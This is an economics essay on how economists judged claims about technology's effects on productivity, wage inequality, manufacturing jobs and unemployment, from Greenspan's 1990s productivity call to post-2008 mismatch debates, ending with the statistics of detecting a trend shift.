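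The table compares the staff's estimates with those collected by Edge and colleagues. The staff's figures are from various months, and the others are from January or February.

| Estimated trend growth, percent a year | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | 0.9 (February) | 1.5 (May) | 1.9 (March) | 3.0 (February) | About 2 (December) | 2.0 (June) |
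| Congressional Budget Office | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of professional forecasters | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Economists mostly recognised the acceleration in 1999 and 2000, four or five years after it began. The Federal Reserve staff then overshot, raising their estimate of trend productivity growth to 3½ percent in August 2000, nearly four times their figure of early 1997, before cutting it to about 2 percent by December 2001. Academic economists raised their estimates more gradually. Blinder, who had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve until early 1996, put the trend at 1.1 percent in 1997. Robert Gordon put it at 1.85 percent in 1999, 2.25 in 2000 and 2.5 in 2003.

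Revised data account for some of these changes. Blinder's 1.1 percent matched the average for the previous 23 years in the data he had, but in later data growth averaged about 1.4 percent from 1973 to 1995. In October 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, began counting business spending on software as investment. Until then it had treated most software as a running cost, like electricity, and so had not counted it in final output.

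The revisions also made the acceleration look larger. The data available in September 1999 showed productivity growing by 2.05 percent a year since the start of 1996. Five months later, Oliner and Sichel reported about 2¾ percent a year for the four years to the end of 1999. Growth in the last two quarters of 1999 was very strong, but it would have had to reach an annual rate of almost 8 percent to explain the whole difference, so revisions probably explain part of it.

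### The case against a new trend

The doubters had a good argument in 1999. In *Has the Productivity Boom Finally Arrived?*, Plosser (1999) accepted that productivity was growing almost a percentage point faster than its 1974–95 average of 1.1 percent. He doubted that this would last, partly because so little of the economy was involved. He cited Gordon's finding that productivity growth in computer manufacturing had risen from 17.8 percent a year in 1972–95 to more than 41 percent since 1996. Growth in the rest of durable-goods manufacturing had slipped from 1.88 to 1.82 percent.

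Computer manufacturing made up only about 1.3 percent of the economy, so a 23-point acceleration in its productivity growth would add about 0.3 points to overall productivity growth. Gordon attributed the rest of the improvement to better measurement of inflation and to the business cycle, since firms get more out of their existing workers in a boom. If he was right, Americans had become much better at making computers without getting better at using them, and much of the gain would disappear in the next recession.

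Plosser also argued that a technological revolution should have raised productivity growth in other rich countries too. But in 1996–98 manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.85 percent a year in Canada and 0.03 percent in Britain. Of the seven countries he compared, only the United States and Germany were doing much better than in the 1980s.

He disagreed with those who thought the boom was hidden in services. A technology that was transforming the whole economy should also speed up growth in industries whose output is easy to measure, but outside durable goods, growth in those industries had not sped up. This is his best argument, because we can use it to distinguish a real boom from a flaw in the data without better data.

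Three kinds of evidence later went against the doubters. The first came from Oliner and Sichel, who repeated their old calculation. Real investment in computers had more than quadrupled since 1995, and they now attributed about two-thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s to the use and manufacture of IT. They had found little effect with the same method when the stock of computers was small, which supports their original explanation of the paradox. But the method calculates the benefit of using computers from what businesses spent on them, assuming a normal return, so it cannot show that the computers earned that return.

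Kevin Stiroh's 2002 comparison of industries was a more direct test of whether computers helped the businesses that bought them. He found that productivity had accelerated more in industries that used IT intensively than in others. Gordon's account implied little difference outside computer manufacturing.

The recession of 2001 made it hard to maintain the other part of Gordon's argument, that the productivity improvement of the late 1990s had been mainly the effect of a boom. Productivity growth normally falls in a recession, but this time it rose. Federal Reserve staff suspected that some of the gain was temporary, because nervous firms were pushing their remaining employees harder. Even so, Gordon raised his estimate.

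In 2008, Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh wrote that early studies had found IT relatively unimportant, and that economists came to see it as a major source of growth only after the investment boom of the late 1990s. They traced its contribution to both faster progress in making IT and heavy investment in using it. They also projected productivity growth of about 2.4 percent a year for the next decade, although growth had already begun to slow again.

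The evidence on computer use is also less settled than it seemed in 2002. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues tested the common view that the paradox had long been resolved, using data on American manufacturing. Outside the computer industry, they found little sign that productivity had grown faster in IT-intensive industries after the late 1990s. Gordon was wrong that the acceleration would be mostly temporary, but he may have been partly right about how much of it came from making computers.

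### Did Greenspan judge well, or was he lucky?

Greenspan reached the right conclusion about the trend several years before most economists, but the stories he heard from businesses cannot have justified much confidence in it. Executives in a boom nearly always report that new equipment is making them more efficient, and those who talk to central bankers mostly run large, successful companies. Even an accurate story about one factory reveals little about the whole economy. This weakens the many accounts that treat his conclusion as a triumph of judgement over models.

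Nobody has kept a full count of such claims, but several in the Federal Reserve's history failed. In 1970 Arthur Burns took two good quarters as proof that managers had reformed, just before the worst productivity slowdown of the postwar period. Volcker and Morris were too optimistic in the early 1980s. In March 1993 Greenspan said he suspected the improvement was "basically real", about two years before the date economists now give for the acceleration. In May 2000 he thought productivity was still accelerating, but the staff began cutting its estimates the following year. The stories suggested faster growth on all these occasions, as they did between 1995 and 1999, when growth did speed up.

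The Corrado and Slifman study was better evidence, but of a long-standing measurement error rather than a recent acceleration in growth. Measured productivity in small service businesses had been falling for two decades, so an error of that kind had probably affected the figures in the 1970s and 1980s too. Correcting it would raise estimated growth in earlier years as well as recent ones. The study found no acceleration.

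Plosser explained why mismeasured growth mattered for interest rates. If statisticians miss one percentage point of growth every year, measured long-run growth of 2.5 percent means true growth of 3.5 percent. A central bank that responds by aiming for measured growth of 3.5 percent is really aiming for true growth of 4.5 percent, which the economy cannot sustain.

Greenspan had a stronger argument from costs:

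growth in labour cost per unit of output = growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity

In 1998 pay in nonfinancial corporations rose by 4.0 percent and productivity by 3.8 percent, so unit labour costs rose by only 0.2 percent. Greenspan distrusted the productivity figures in early 1997 and used the same arithmetic in reverse. Profits were strong and he saw no sign that unit labour costs were rising, so he inferred that productivity was growing about as fast as pay, or roughly 3 percent a year. The inference was reasonable but not certain, because profits can also rise when other costs fall. The staff pointed out that cheap imports were holding down inflation.

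National income figures also helped Greenspan's case. Statisticians can measure the economy by adding up what people spend or what they earn, and the two totals should match. In August 1999 the official productivity figure, based on spending, showed only 1.3 percent growth in the second quarter. He noted that income data put growth over the previous four quarters at around 3½ percent.

The most convincing evidence may have been the record of forecasts. For several years the staff predicted slower growth and higher inflation than the country had, and private forecasters also overpredicted inflation for most of the 1990s. Forecasters who make these errors year after year are probably underestimating what the economy can produce. The errors are therefore evidence that something had changed, but not that computers had caused it. Greenspan had explained low inflation by workers' fear of losing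 their jobs, but in February 1999 he dropped that theory and put more weight on global competition and new technology.

A correct view of productivity did not settle what to do about interest rates either. The staff argued that faster productivity growth raises demand before it raises supply, because companies invest immediately and households spend more as share prices rise. In their simulations, a one-point rise in productivity growth lowered inflation only temporarily. The committee largely accepted this view in 1999 and 2000 and raised rates, although Greenspan still saw little inflation.

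Greenspan's judgement looks best in 1996 and 1997, when several imperfect signs agreed and he acted on them cautiously. He argued against raising rates yet, a decision the committee could reverse if inflation rose, and did not use his theory to push for a large stimulus. He was also lucky in his timing, because the same faith in business reports would have misled him in 1984 and did mislead him in 1993.

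### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later offered a reason why optimism about a technology often coincides with disappointing productivity figures. Companies that adopt a major technology also have to redesign their work, train people and develop new products. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but not most of the value it creates. Measured productivity therefore falls or grows too slowly at first, then rises steeply, in a J-shaped curve.

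Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output. Their company buys computers and asks ten of them to spend a year redesigning its procedures. The other 90 produce 90 units, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, although the ten workers have created something valuable. The next year all 100 workers use the new procedures and produce 110 units. Measured output per worker rises by 22 percent, although the real improvement on the original level is 10 percent.

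Total factor productivity is distorted in the second year as well. The new procedures are a form of capital, like a machine, and part of the extra output is the return on the year spent creating them. Statisticians who do not count that capital credit all of its output to total factor productivity. The error in measured growth is roughly:

understatement = (unmeasured investment's share of output × its growth) − (unmeasured capital's share of income × its growth)

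For example, early in a boom unmeasured investment might equal 4 percent of output and grow by 25 percent a year, which hides 1 point of growth. If the capital already built up earns 0.5 percent of income and grows by 40 percent a year, it offsets 0.2 points, so productivity growth is understated by 0.8 points. Later, investment might level off while the capital earns 5 percent of income and grows by 10 percent a year, so productivity growth is overstated by 0.5 points.

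Software is a real example of the early stage. Before October 1999, when a company paid its own programmers to write a program, their hours counted in the productivity figures but the program did not count as investment. Greenspan complained that training went uncounted in a similar way.

Companies' returns on computers also fit. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied several hundred large firms from 1987 to 1991 and found that an extra dollar of computer capital brought in about 81 cents a year. After subtracting 30 percent for depreciation and a fall in price like that of 1997, about 17 cents would remain, four times the ordinary return that Oliner and Sichel assumed. One explanation is that the estimate credited computers with gains from the training and reorganisation that came with them. Another is that well-run firms bought more computers.

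In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the unmeasured investment associated with computer hardware and software would raise the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure. The result depends heavily on the size of that investment, which they inferred from the stock market by calculating how much more investors valued a company's technology than it had cost. Investors can badly misjudge that value, as they did in 2000.

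In its early years, a technology that will eventually transform the economy can produce the same weak productivity figures as one that never will. To help tell the two apart, economists could use records of how many hours companies spend on training and redesign, and check whether the companies that invested first pull ahead a few years later.

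## Were computers and automation rightly blamed for changes in pay and jobs?

Economists who could not find the effects of computers in the productivity figures thought they could see them in pay. American college graduates earned 38 percent more than people with only a high school education in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989. The number of graduates had also grown, which should have held their pay down, so most economists inferred that employers' demand for them had grown faster. They attributed this to skill-biased technological change, which raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of others, and computers were the obvious example.

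The evidence that technology changed pay was indirect. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, which summarises a review by the economist David Autor, notes that the standard model of a "race" between education and technology does not measure technology directly. Economists inferred its effect from the changes in pay that the supply of graduates could not explain. Like total factor productivity, this estimate is a remainder, so it can show how much demand for graduates has shifted but not why.

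### A premium for using a computer

Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, looked for something more direct. The government's Current Population Survey had asked workers in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer on the job. The share who did rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. Alan Krueger, then at Princeton, had pay data for about 13,000 workers in each year, and he estimated an equation of this form:

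log of hourly pay = effects of schooling, experience and other recorded traits + premium × (1 for a computer user, 0 for anyone else) + everything unrecorded

In 1989 computer users earned 38.4 percent more per hour than non-users. Among workers with the same schooling, experience, sex and union status, the gap was 20.6 percent, and within detailed occupations and industries it was 11.4 percent. Krueger estimated the premium at 10 to 15 percent.

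The premium measures the effect of computers only if unrecorded traits, such as talent or drive, are unrelated to who gets a computer. To test this, Krueger compared people who used a computer only at home, who earned 7 percent more than non-users, with people who used one only at work, who earned about 18 percent more. He also found that secretaries with computers earned 9 percent more than secretaries without them. Temporary employment agencies he telephoned reported paying secretaries with computer skills an average of $12.77 an hour and otherwise identical secretaries $9.14. In a separate survey of young high-school graduates, accounting for test scores and school grades hardly changed the premium.

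He then asked how much of the growing reward for education came from computers, since educated workers were more likely to use them. An extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.6 percent in 1984 and 8.6 percent in 1989, a rise of 1.02 percentage points. Among workers with the same computer use, the rise was 0.64 points, so computers accounted for 37 percent of the total rise. When he let the pay premium for computer use vary with schooling, computers accounted for about half.

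Krueger called his causal interpretation tentative, but his study, published in a journal in 1993, was very influential. Later that decade, he, Autor and Lawrence Katz extended the argument. According to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, they concluded that computers might explain 30 to 50 percent of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970.

### Pencils and chairs

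*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1996) applied Krueger's method to three West German surveys from 1979, 1985–86 and 1991–92, each with slightly under 30,000 workers. The German wage premium for using a computer was similar to the American one. But the surveys also covered other tools, and the premium for using most of those seemed just as large.

| What the worker used or did | Difference in hourly pay, percent |
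|---|---|
| Computer | 11 to 17 |
| Telephone | 12 to 14 |
| Pen or pencil | 11 to 13 |
| Calculator | 9 to 13 |
| Worked sitting down | 10 |
| Hand tools such as hammers | −10 |

Nobody thinks that pencils or chairs made German workers 12 percent more productive in the 1980s. People who write, telephone and sit at work have office jobs, which pay better and attract people with skills that surveys do not record. The higher pay of computer users could have the same explanation. DiNardo and Pischke thought that an economist mistakenly given the pencil data instead of the computer data would probably not have noticed from the results.

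Some of DiNardo and Pischke's other evidence also weakened the claim that using computers raised pay. In the 1979 survey, about two-thirds of people with computer skills did not use a computer at work, yet they earned roughly 14 percent more than similar workers without those skills. DiNardo and Pischke cite a French study that followed the same workers over time. Computer users earned 7 percent more than others, but workers who began using computers gained less than 1 percent. Krueger had found that pay grew faster in occupations where computer use spread faster. That relationship disappeared when DiNardo and Pischke allowed for each occupation's average schooling at the start.

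The pencil result shows that Krueger's comparison would have produced a premium whether or not computers affected pay. It does not show that computers had no effect, and DiNardo and Pischke did not say it did. The claim that computers had widened the pay gap lost its best direct evidence and again depended on inference. American data gave Krueger slightly more support, because the premium for using a calculator at work was only a fifth of the premium for using a computer. However, that sample contained only people a few years out of high school.

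### Why did inequality rise when it did?

In 2002 David Card and John DiNardo asked whether the spread of computers could explain changes in American pay. Inequality rose sharply in the early 1980s, though fewer than 10 percent of workplaces had a personal computer in 1984, according to Krueger's own figures. It then levelled off during the 1990s, while computers kept getting cheaper and more widespread. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a Levy Economics Institute working paper, makes the same point about timing and adds that most estimates of the pay premium for using a computer are too high.

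The fall in the real value of the federal minimum wage fits the timing of the pay changes better. The minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from January 1981 to April 1990, while consumer prices rose by almost half, so it lost about a third of its purchasing power. Pay at the bottom fell behind in those years and stopped doing so when Congress raised the minimum. Unions, which tend to narrow pay gaps, also represented a falling share of employees throughout the period. In 1996 DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux found that the decline in unions mattered for men's pay, while the minimum wage mattered most for women's.

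Card and DiNardo also listed changes that skill-biased technology did not explain well. The pay gap between men and women narrowed in the 1980s. Women used computers more than men did, but they gained on men in most occupations, with or without computers. The extra pay for having a degree also rose much more for young workers than for older ones.

Defenders of the technology explanation replied that pay gaps in the 1990s had followed two different patterns. Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney showed in 2008 that the gap between low-paid and middle-paid workers had stopped growing, while the gap between middle-paid and high-paid workers had grown steadily since about 1980. A minimum wage can explain the first pattern but has little effect on the pay of lawyers and managers.

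### From computers to tasks

Economists made progress on this question when they shifted from asking who had a computer to asking what computers could do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) divided work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine tasks, whose rules nobody could write down. Bookkeeping is routine in this sense, even though it takes training. The paper's examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a cheque, though machines can now do both.

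Their model fits in one line:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable, so routine workers' pay falls when computers become cheaper. Nonroutine workers become more valuable because they have more routine work to build on, as when a lawyer can search every past case in seconds.

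Suppose β is one half, so each kind of work earns half of the output. With 100 units of nonroutine labour and 100 of routine work, output is 100 and each unit earns 0.5. If cheap computers raise the amount of routine work to 400, output rises to the square root of 400 × 100, or 200. Each unit of nonroutine labour now earns 1, and each unit of routine work, whether done by a person or a machine, earns 0.25.

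This account can be tested because it implies where and when the effects should appear. Autor and colleagues matched a government dictionary of job requirements with four decades of employment records. From the 1970s on, the economy used less routine labour and more nonroutine labour. The shift came mainly in industries that were computerising quickly, and it occurred at every level of schooling. The same industries showed almost no shift in the 1960s, before most businesses had computers. If an older trend in those industries had been responsible, it should have been visible then. Autor and colleagues calculated that the change in tasks could explain 60 percent of the growth in demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998, and that almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same.

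The German data later supported this view too. *The returns to pencil use revisited* used a newer wave of the survey and found that the pencil premium had disappeared by 1998–99. A later version, *Returns to pencil use revisited*, found that the spread of computers, but not of pencils, moved occupations away from routine tasks and towards analysis and dealing with people.

In 2022 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured how much work automation had taken from each of 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. The groups were defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. Acemoglu and Restrepo identified industries where automation had cut labour's share of income and worked out how heavily each group had depended on routine jobs there. For example, if a group earned half of its pay in an industry where machines replaced it in a fifth of its tasks, it lost a tenth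 of its work, provided its other tasks did not change. Groups that lost more work had much slower wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in relative pay between groups to this process.

Their account also shows how automation can change pay a great deal without raising productivity much. If a machine does for 95 cents what a worker did for a dollar, the firm saves only 5 cents, but the worker loses a dollar of income. The Solow paradox is therefore a weaker objection to the technology explanation than it seemed in the early 1990s, when critics argued that a force strong enough to reshape pay should have raised productivity growth.

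### Where opinion on pay rests now

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) later estimated in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation accounted for 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980. About a fifth of that effect arises because firms first automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, and workers who lose those jobs lose the extra pay.

Other economists attribute similar shares to policy. Wolcott (2026) calculates that weaker unemployment insurance, lower minimum wages and less bargaining power explain half of the rise since the 1960s in the ratio of pay near the top of the scale to pay near the bottom (the 90/10 ratio). Vogel (2025) finds in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage* that the effect of a minimum wage on pay starts small and grows over about three years, so studies of its immediate effect understate the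 full effect. On his estimates, the falling minimum wage helps to explain the drop in less educated workers' pay in the 1980s, as Card and DiNardo had argued.

The two halves cannot be added together to give a complete explanation, because Acemoglu and Restrepo explain gaps between groups of workers since 1980, while Wolcott explains the gap between high and low earners over a longer period. The causes also interact, since unions may slow automation and may also be weakened by it.

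The best argument that policy contributed to inequality comes from comparing countries. According to The American Prospect's (2026) review of Arindrajit Dube's book on wages, Dube accepts that technology and trade mattered but thinks they cannot explain why inequality is so much greater in the United States than in other rich countries, which bought the same computers.

Katz, who did much to establish the technology explanation, now gives it a smaller role in recent decades. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025), he still treats the gap between college and non-college workers as a key driver of inequality. In slides on the same subject, he attributes 75 percent of the increase in inequality from 1980 to 2000 to the rising reward for education, but only 33 percent of the increase from 2000 to 2023.

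US wage inequality has also fallen since 2019. Aboobaker and Skott (2025), in *The recent compression of US wage inequality*, report an estimate by Autor and colleagues that this fall has reversed about a third of the rise in the 90/10 gap between 1980 and 2019. Autor's team credits the tight labour market after the pandemic, in which low-paid workers could easily change jobs. Technology did not go backwards in those years, so some of the earlier rise must have had other causes, or at least causes that a strong labour market can offset.

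Most specialists now accept that automation of routine work, falling minimum wages and weaker unions were all major causes of rising American inequality. Few would rely on Krueger's original estimate of the wage premium for computer use. He was probably right that computers mattered, but his method could not have shown it.

### Automation and unemployment in the early 1960s

Claims that machines reduce the total number of jobs, rather than change which workers employers want, have usually appeared during slow recoveries. In the early 1960s there was good reason to worry. The lowest annual unemployment rate between recessions had risen from 2.9 percent in 1953 to 4.1 percent in 1956 and 5.5 percent in 1959, so each recovery seemed to leave more people out of work than the last. In 1963, more than two years after the latest recession ended, the rate still averaged 5.7 percent.

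Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, told a Senate committee that year that automation had "twisted" the demand for labour away from people with little schooling and towards the well educated. Since 1950, unemployment had risen among the least educated men and fallen among graduates. He predicted that if the government simply raised spending, employers would run out of educated workers long before unemployment fell to 4 percent.

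In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It went much further than Killingsworth, arguing that computers and self-regulating machines were creating a system of almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labour. It called on the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, because jobs would no longer be a reliable way to distribute it.

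Walter Heller, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, and Robert Solow, who had worked on its staff, attributed high unemployment to weak demand. They pointed out that blue-collar and less educated workers always suffer most when unemployment is high. If automation had created a new problem, these workers' unemployment rates should have been unusually high relative to everyone else's, but the Council found little sign of that. There were also few unfilled jobs. The remedy was a large tax cut, which Johnson signed in February 1964, about a month before he received the memorandum.

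Unemployment was 5.4 percent that February. It fell to 5.0 percent by December, 4.4 percent by July 1965 and 4.0 percent by the end of 1965, and averaged 3.8 percent in 1966. The shortage of educated workers that Killingsworth had expected did not keep the rate from falling below 4 percent. Spending on the Vietnam War and the growing draft helped lower unemployment from the second half of 1965, and Killingsworth later argued that the draft and federal training programmes had made the figures look better than they were. But unemployment had already fallen by a full point before the war could have made much difference.

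Congress had also set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which included Solow and reported in February 1966. The commissioners agreed that technical progress had quickened since the war but saw no sharp break. They concluded that machines helped determine who lost their jobs, but that the general level of demand was by far the most important influence on how many people were unemployed and for how long. In their phrase, "technology eliminates jobs, not work". They still proposed half a million public service jobs for people the recovery left behind.

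Autor and colleagues quote a 1954 forecast by the management writer Peter Drucker that came closer than the memorandum. He predicted that new technology would require enormous numbers of trained people instead of making labour superfluous. Killingsworth's twist also looks better now than it did in 1966, because demand later moved towards the educated, but he was wrong to think that it explained the unemployment of 1963.

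The fall in unemployment showed that demand could create jobs, as Heller and Solow had argued, but many officials also took it as support for the 4 percent natural rate of unemployment, which misled them in the 1970s. Consumer price inflation rose from 1.6 percent in 1965 to 5.5 percent by 1969.

### Where did the factory jobs go?

From the late 1960s to 2000, American manufacturing employed between about 16 and 20 million people. Employment then fell by almost 6 million, from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in early 2010.

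Many economists blamed rising productivity for the loss of factory jobs. Official figures showed factory output growing about as fast as the rest of the economy, so manufacturers were apparently making more goods with fewer people. As late as 2015, Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University attributed about 88 percent of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to productivity growth.

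Susan Houseman, of the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, found that the computer and electronics industry was responsible for most of this picture. It made up only about an eighth of manufacturing, but the quality adjustments that had made computer makers look so productive in the 1980s were still raising its measured output. If one tenth of manufacturing grows by 20 percent a year and the rest does not grow, total manufacturing output grows by 2 percent a year. Outside the computer industry, manufacturing output hardly grew after 2000. The measured boom in computers reflected better products rather than more American factories making them, since much of the assembly was moving to Asia. Economists who studied the Solow paradox already knew that computers dominated the manufacturing figures, but many who wrote about factory jobs did not take this into account.

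Houseman also objected to equating productivity growth with automation. Suppose one factory makes 200 chairs with 100 workers and another makes 100 chairs with 100 workers. Average output is 1.5 chairs per worker. If cheap imports put the second factory out of business, the average rises to 2, although nobody has installed a machine. Someone looking only at the totals might conclude that technology had raised productivity by a third and eliminated half of the jobs.

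Imports had changed greatly. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007, which differed in how much their industries competed with Chinese goods such as furniture or toys. To separate the effects of Chinese competition from those of problems within the United States, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict how much competition each area faced. Areas that faced more competition lost more manufacturing jobs, and their unemployment rose. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese imports.

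A later study with Acemoglu and Brendan Price estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. About 1 million of these were in manufacturing, and the rest were at suppliers and local businesses outside it.

In 2015 Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the effects of computers and Chinese imports on local employment. Areas with many routine jobs, where computers should have had the greatest effect, lost some of those jobs, but other jobs largely replaced them, so total employment changed little. Areas exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs overall. This comparison is stronger evidence than the national figures because both kinds of area went through the same booms and recessions.

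However, Chinese imports explain only a minority of the manufacturing jobs lost after 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots reduced employment by several hundred thousand jobs between 1990 and 2007, and two recessions permanently closed many factories. Manufacturing's share of employment had also been falling since the 1950s in the United States, and since about the 1970s in most other rich countries, partly because productivity grew faster in factories than in services. Automation explains that gradual decline better than it explains the sudden drop after 2000.

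In the 1990s most economists concluded that trade with poor countries had widened pay gaps by only a few percent, and that technology was the main cause. DiNardo and Pischke begin their study with a 1994 remark by Paul Krugman that technology's leading role seemed "undeniable". In his 2018 essay *Globalization: What Did We Miss?*, Krugman thought the calculations behind that consensus had been reasonable for the mid-1990s, when manufactured imports from developing countries equalled about 2 percent of rich countries' output.

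Economists did not foresee how fast those imports would grow, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They also ignored trade deficits, which grew in the same years and moved spending from American factories to foreign ones. And because they had studied how trade affected the pay of broad groups, such as all workers without degrees, they could overlook losses that were small for the whole country but ruinous for a town whose main employer made furniture.

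### Mismatch after the financial crisis

Unemployment rose from 4.6 percent in 2006 to 10 percent in October 2009, and a year later it was still above 9 percent even though employers were advertising more jobs. In past recoveries, unemployment had fallen as vacancies rose, a relationship that economists call the Beveridge curve. In August 2010 Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, argued that firms had jobs but could not find suitable workers. He estimated that unemployment would have been about 6.5 percent instead of 9.5 percent if the old relationship had held, and said that the central bank could do little about the difference.

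*Race Against the Machine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, published in October 2011, added a technological explanation to such arguments. They thought that weak demand only partly explained the missing jobs, and that computers were improving too quickly for workers' skills and companies' ways of working to keep up. Firms were buying equipment again but hiring few people. The book's examples were hard to dismiss, and included Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions on a quiz show.

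Ayşegül Şahin, Joseph Song, Giorgio Topa and Giovanni Violante measured mismatch directly, in a study published in 2014. They compared the jobs on offer in each industry, occupation and region with the people looking for work there. In its simplest form, with vacancies and job seekers equally important for hiring, their index is:

mismatch = 1 − sum over occupations of √(share of vacancies × share of the unemployed)

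Suppose two occupations each have half of the vacancies, but one has 80 percent of the unemployed. Multiplying each occupation's share of vacancies by its share of the unemployed and taking the square root gives about 0.63 and 0.32. These add up to 0.95, so the mismatch index is 0.05, meaning that mismatch reduces hires by 5 percent. The index would be zero if the unemployed were spread evenly. Şahin and her co-authors also allowed for differences in productivity and in how easily each occupation fills its vacancies.

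They found that mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most about a third of the rise in unemployment, or less than 2 of the 5.4 percentage points. Mismatch between regions explained almost none of it. Mismatch rose during the recession and was already falling in 2010, as would be expected of a cyclical problem. Edward Lazear and James Spletzer reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after looking at changes in industries and in the age and education of the workforce.

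Unemployment then fell to 5.6 percent at the end of 2014 and 3.5 percent by late 2019, with inflation below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. In early 2012 most officials who set interest rates had put long-run unemployment between 5.2 and 6 percent. By the end of 2019 their median estimate was 4.1 percent. Kocherlakota had changed his mind by September 2012, when he proposed keeping interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent.

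The unemployment rate overstated the recovery for some years, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. But by early 2020 the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job was back at its pre-crisis level. Productivity growth was also evidence against the technology explanation. If machines had been replacing workers quickly enough to keep unemployment high, output per hour should have been growing fast, but it grew unusually slowly in the 2010s.

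Brynjolfsson and McAfee accurately described the machines of 2011, some of which later became important. But they wrongly blamed those machines for a shortage of jobs that had begun with a financial crisis.

### Which claims held up?

Claims that technology changed which workers employers wanted have held up better than claims that it reduced the number of jobs. One reason is that economists can test the first kind by comparing people, industries or towns at the same moment. A recession affects towns whether or not they are exposed to the technology, so comparing them largely removes its effect. Testing the second kind this way would require a second United States that had the same recession but no computers. Those who blamed machines for unemployment in 1963 and 2010 relied on timing, and both times a slow recovery happened to coincide with impressive machines.

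Krueger compared thousands of similar workers to estimate the pay premium for using a computer, but he still could not separate the effect of the computer from the kind of person who had one. Autor, Levy and Murnane's account was more convincing because it explained what computers did and predicted where they should have no effect. In the 1960s, when there were few computers, there was almost no shift away from routine work. DiNardo and Pischke made a similar check by applying Krueger's method to pencils, which could not have caused the difference in pay. The same checks apply to claims that AI has made employers hire fewer young workers.

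The weaker claims also tended to attribute to technology whatever other causes seemed too small to explain. The productivity explanation for lost factory jobs did this, and it lasted until researchers measured imports town by town. Economists had considered this mistaken view more respectable than blaming China. The people who blamed China were mostly trade unionists and local politicians, whose evidence was anecdotal but more accurate than the national figures.

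Mistakes about total employment were recognised fairly quickly. Within two years of the tax cut, unemployment fell below the lowest level Killingsworth thought possible, and mismatch had faded as an explanation within about five years of Kocherlakota's speech. The argument over pay has gone on far longer. Inequality began rising around 1980, Krueger published his estimate of the pay premium for computer use in 1993, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of how much automation contributed came in 2022, after more than forty years of data.

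## How long does it take to tell a new trend from noise?

Economists took years to recognise both the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and the revival of the 1990s. Some of that delay was avoidable, but much of it came from noise in the productivity figures. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much.

### Counting quarters

American productivity has grown by a little over 2 percent a year since the Second World War, but economists can learn almost nothing about the trend from a single quarter. Kahn and Rich report in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that annualized growth was either above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters since 1947. The standard deviation, a measure of how far quarters typically lie from the average, is nearly 4 percentage points.

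Averaging many quarters reduces the noise. If each quarter's noise is independent of the next, the average of n quarters has a standard error of 4 ÷ √n. By convention, economists want a change to be at least two standard errors in size before they treat it as real. This gives:

quarters needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ size of the shift)²

Detecting a shift of 1.5 points, the size of the 1973 slowdown, takes (8 ÷ 1.5)², or about 28 quarters, which is seven years. A shift of 1 point takes 64 quarters, or 16 years.

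Quarterly growth has become less erratic, which makes a new trend easier to tell from noise. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) reports a standard deviation of 4.2 points for 1948 to 1973, 3.0 for 1974 to 1995 and 2.5 for 1996 to 2002. Revised figures for 2000 to 2015 give 2.9.

| Standard deviation of quarterly growth | Quarters to detect a 1.5-point shift | Quarters to detect a 1-point shift |
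|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 28 | 64 |
| 2.9 points | 15 | 34 |
| 2.5 points | 11 | 25 |

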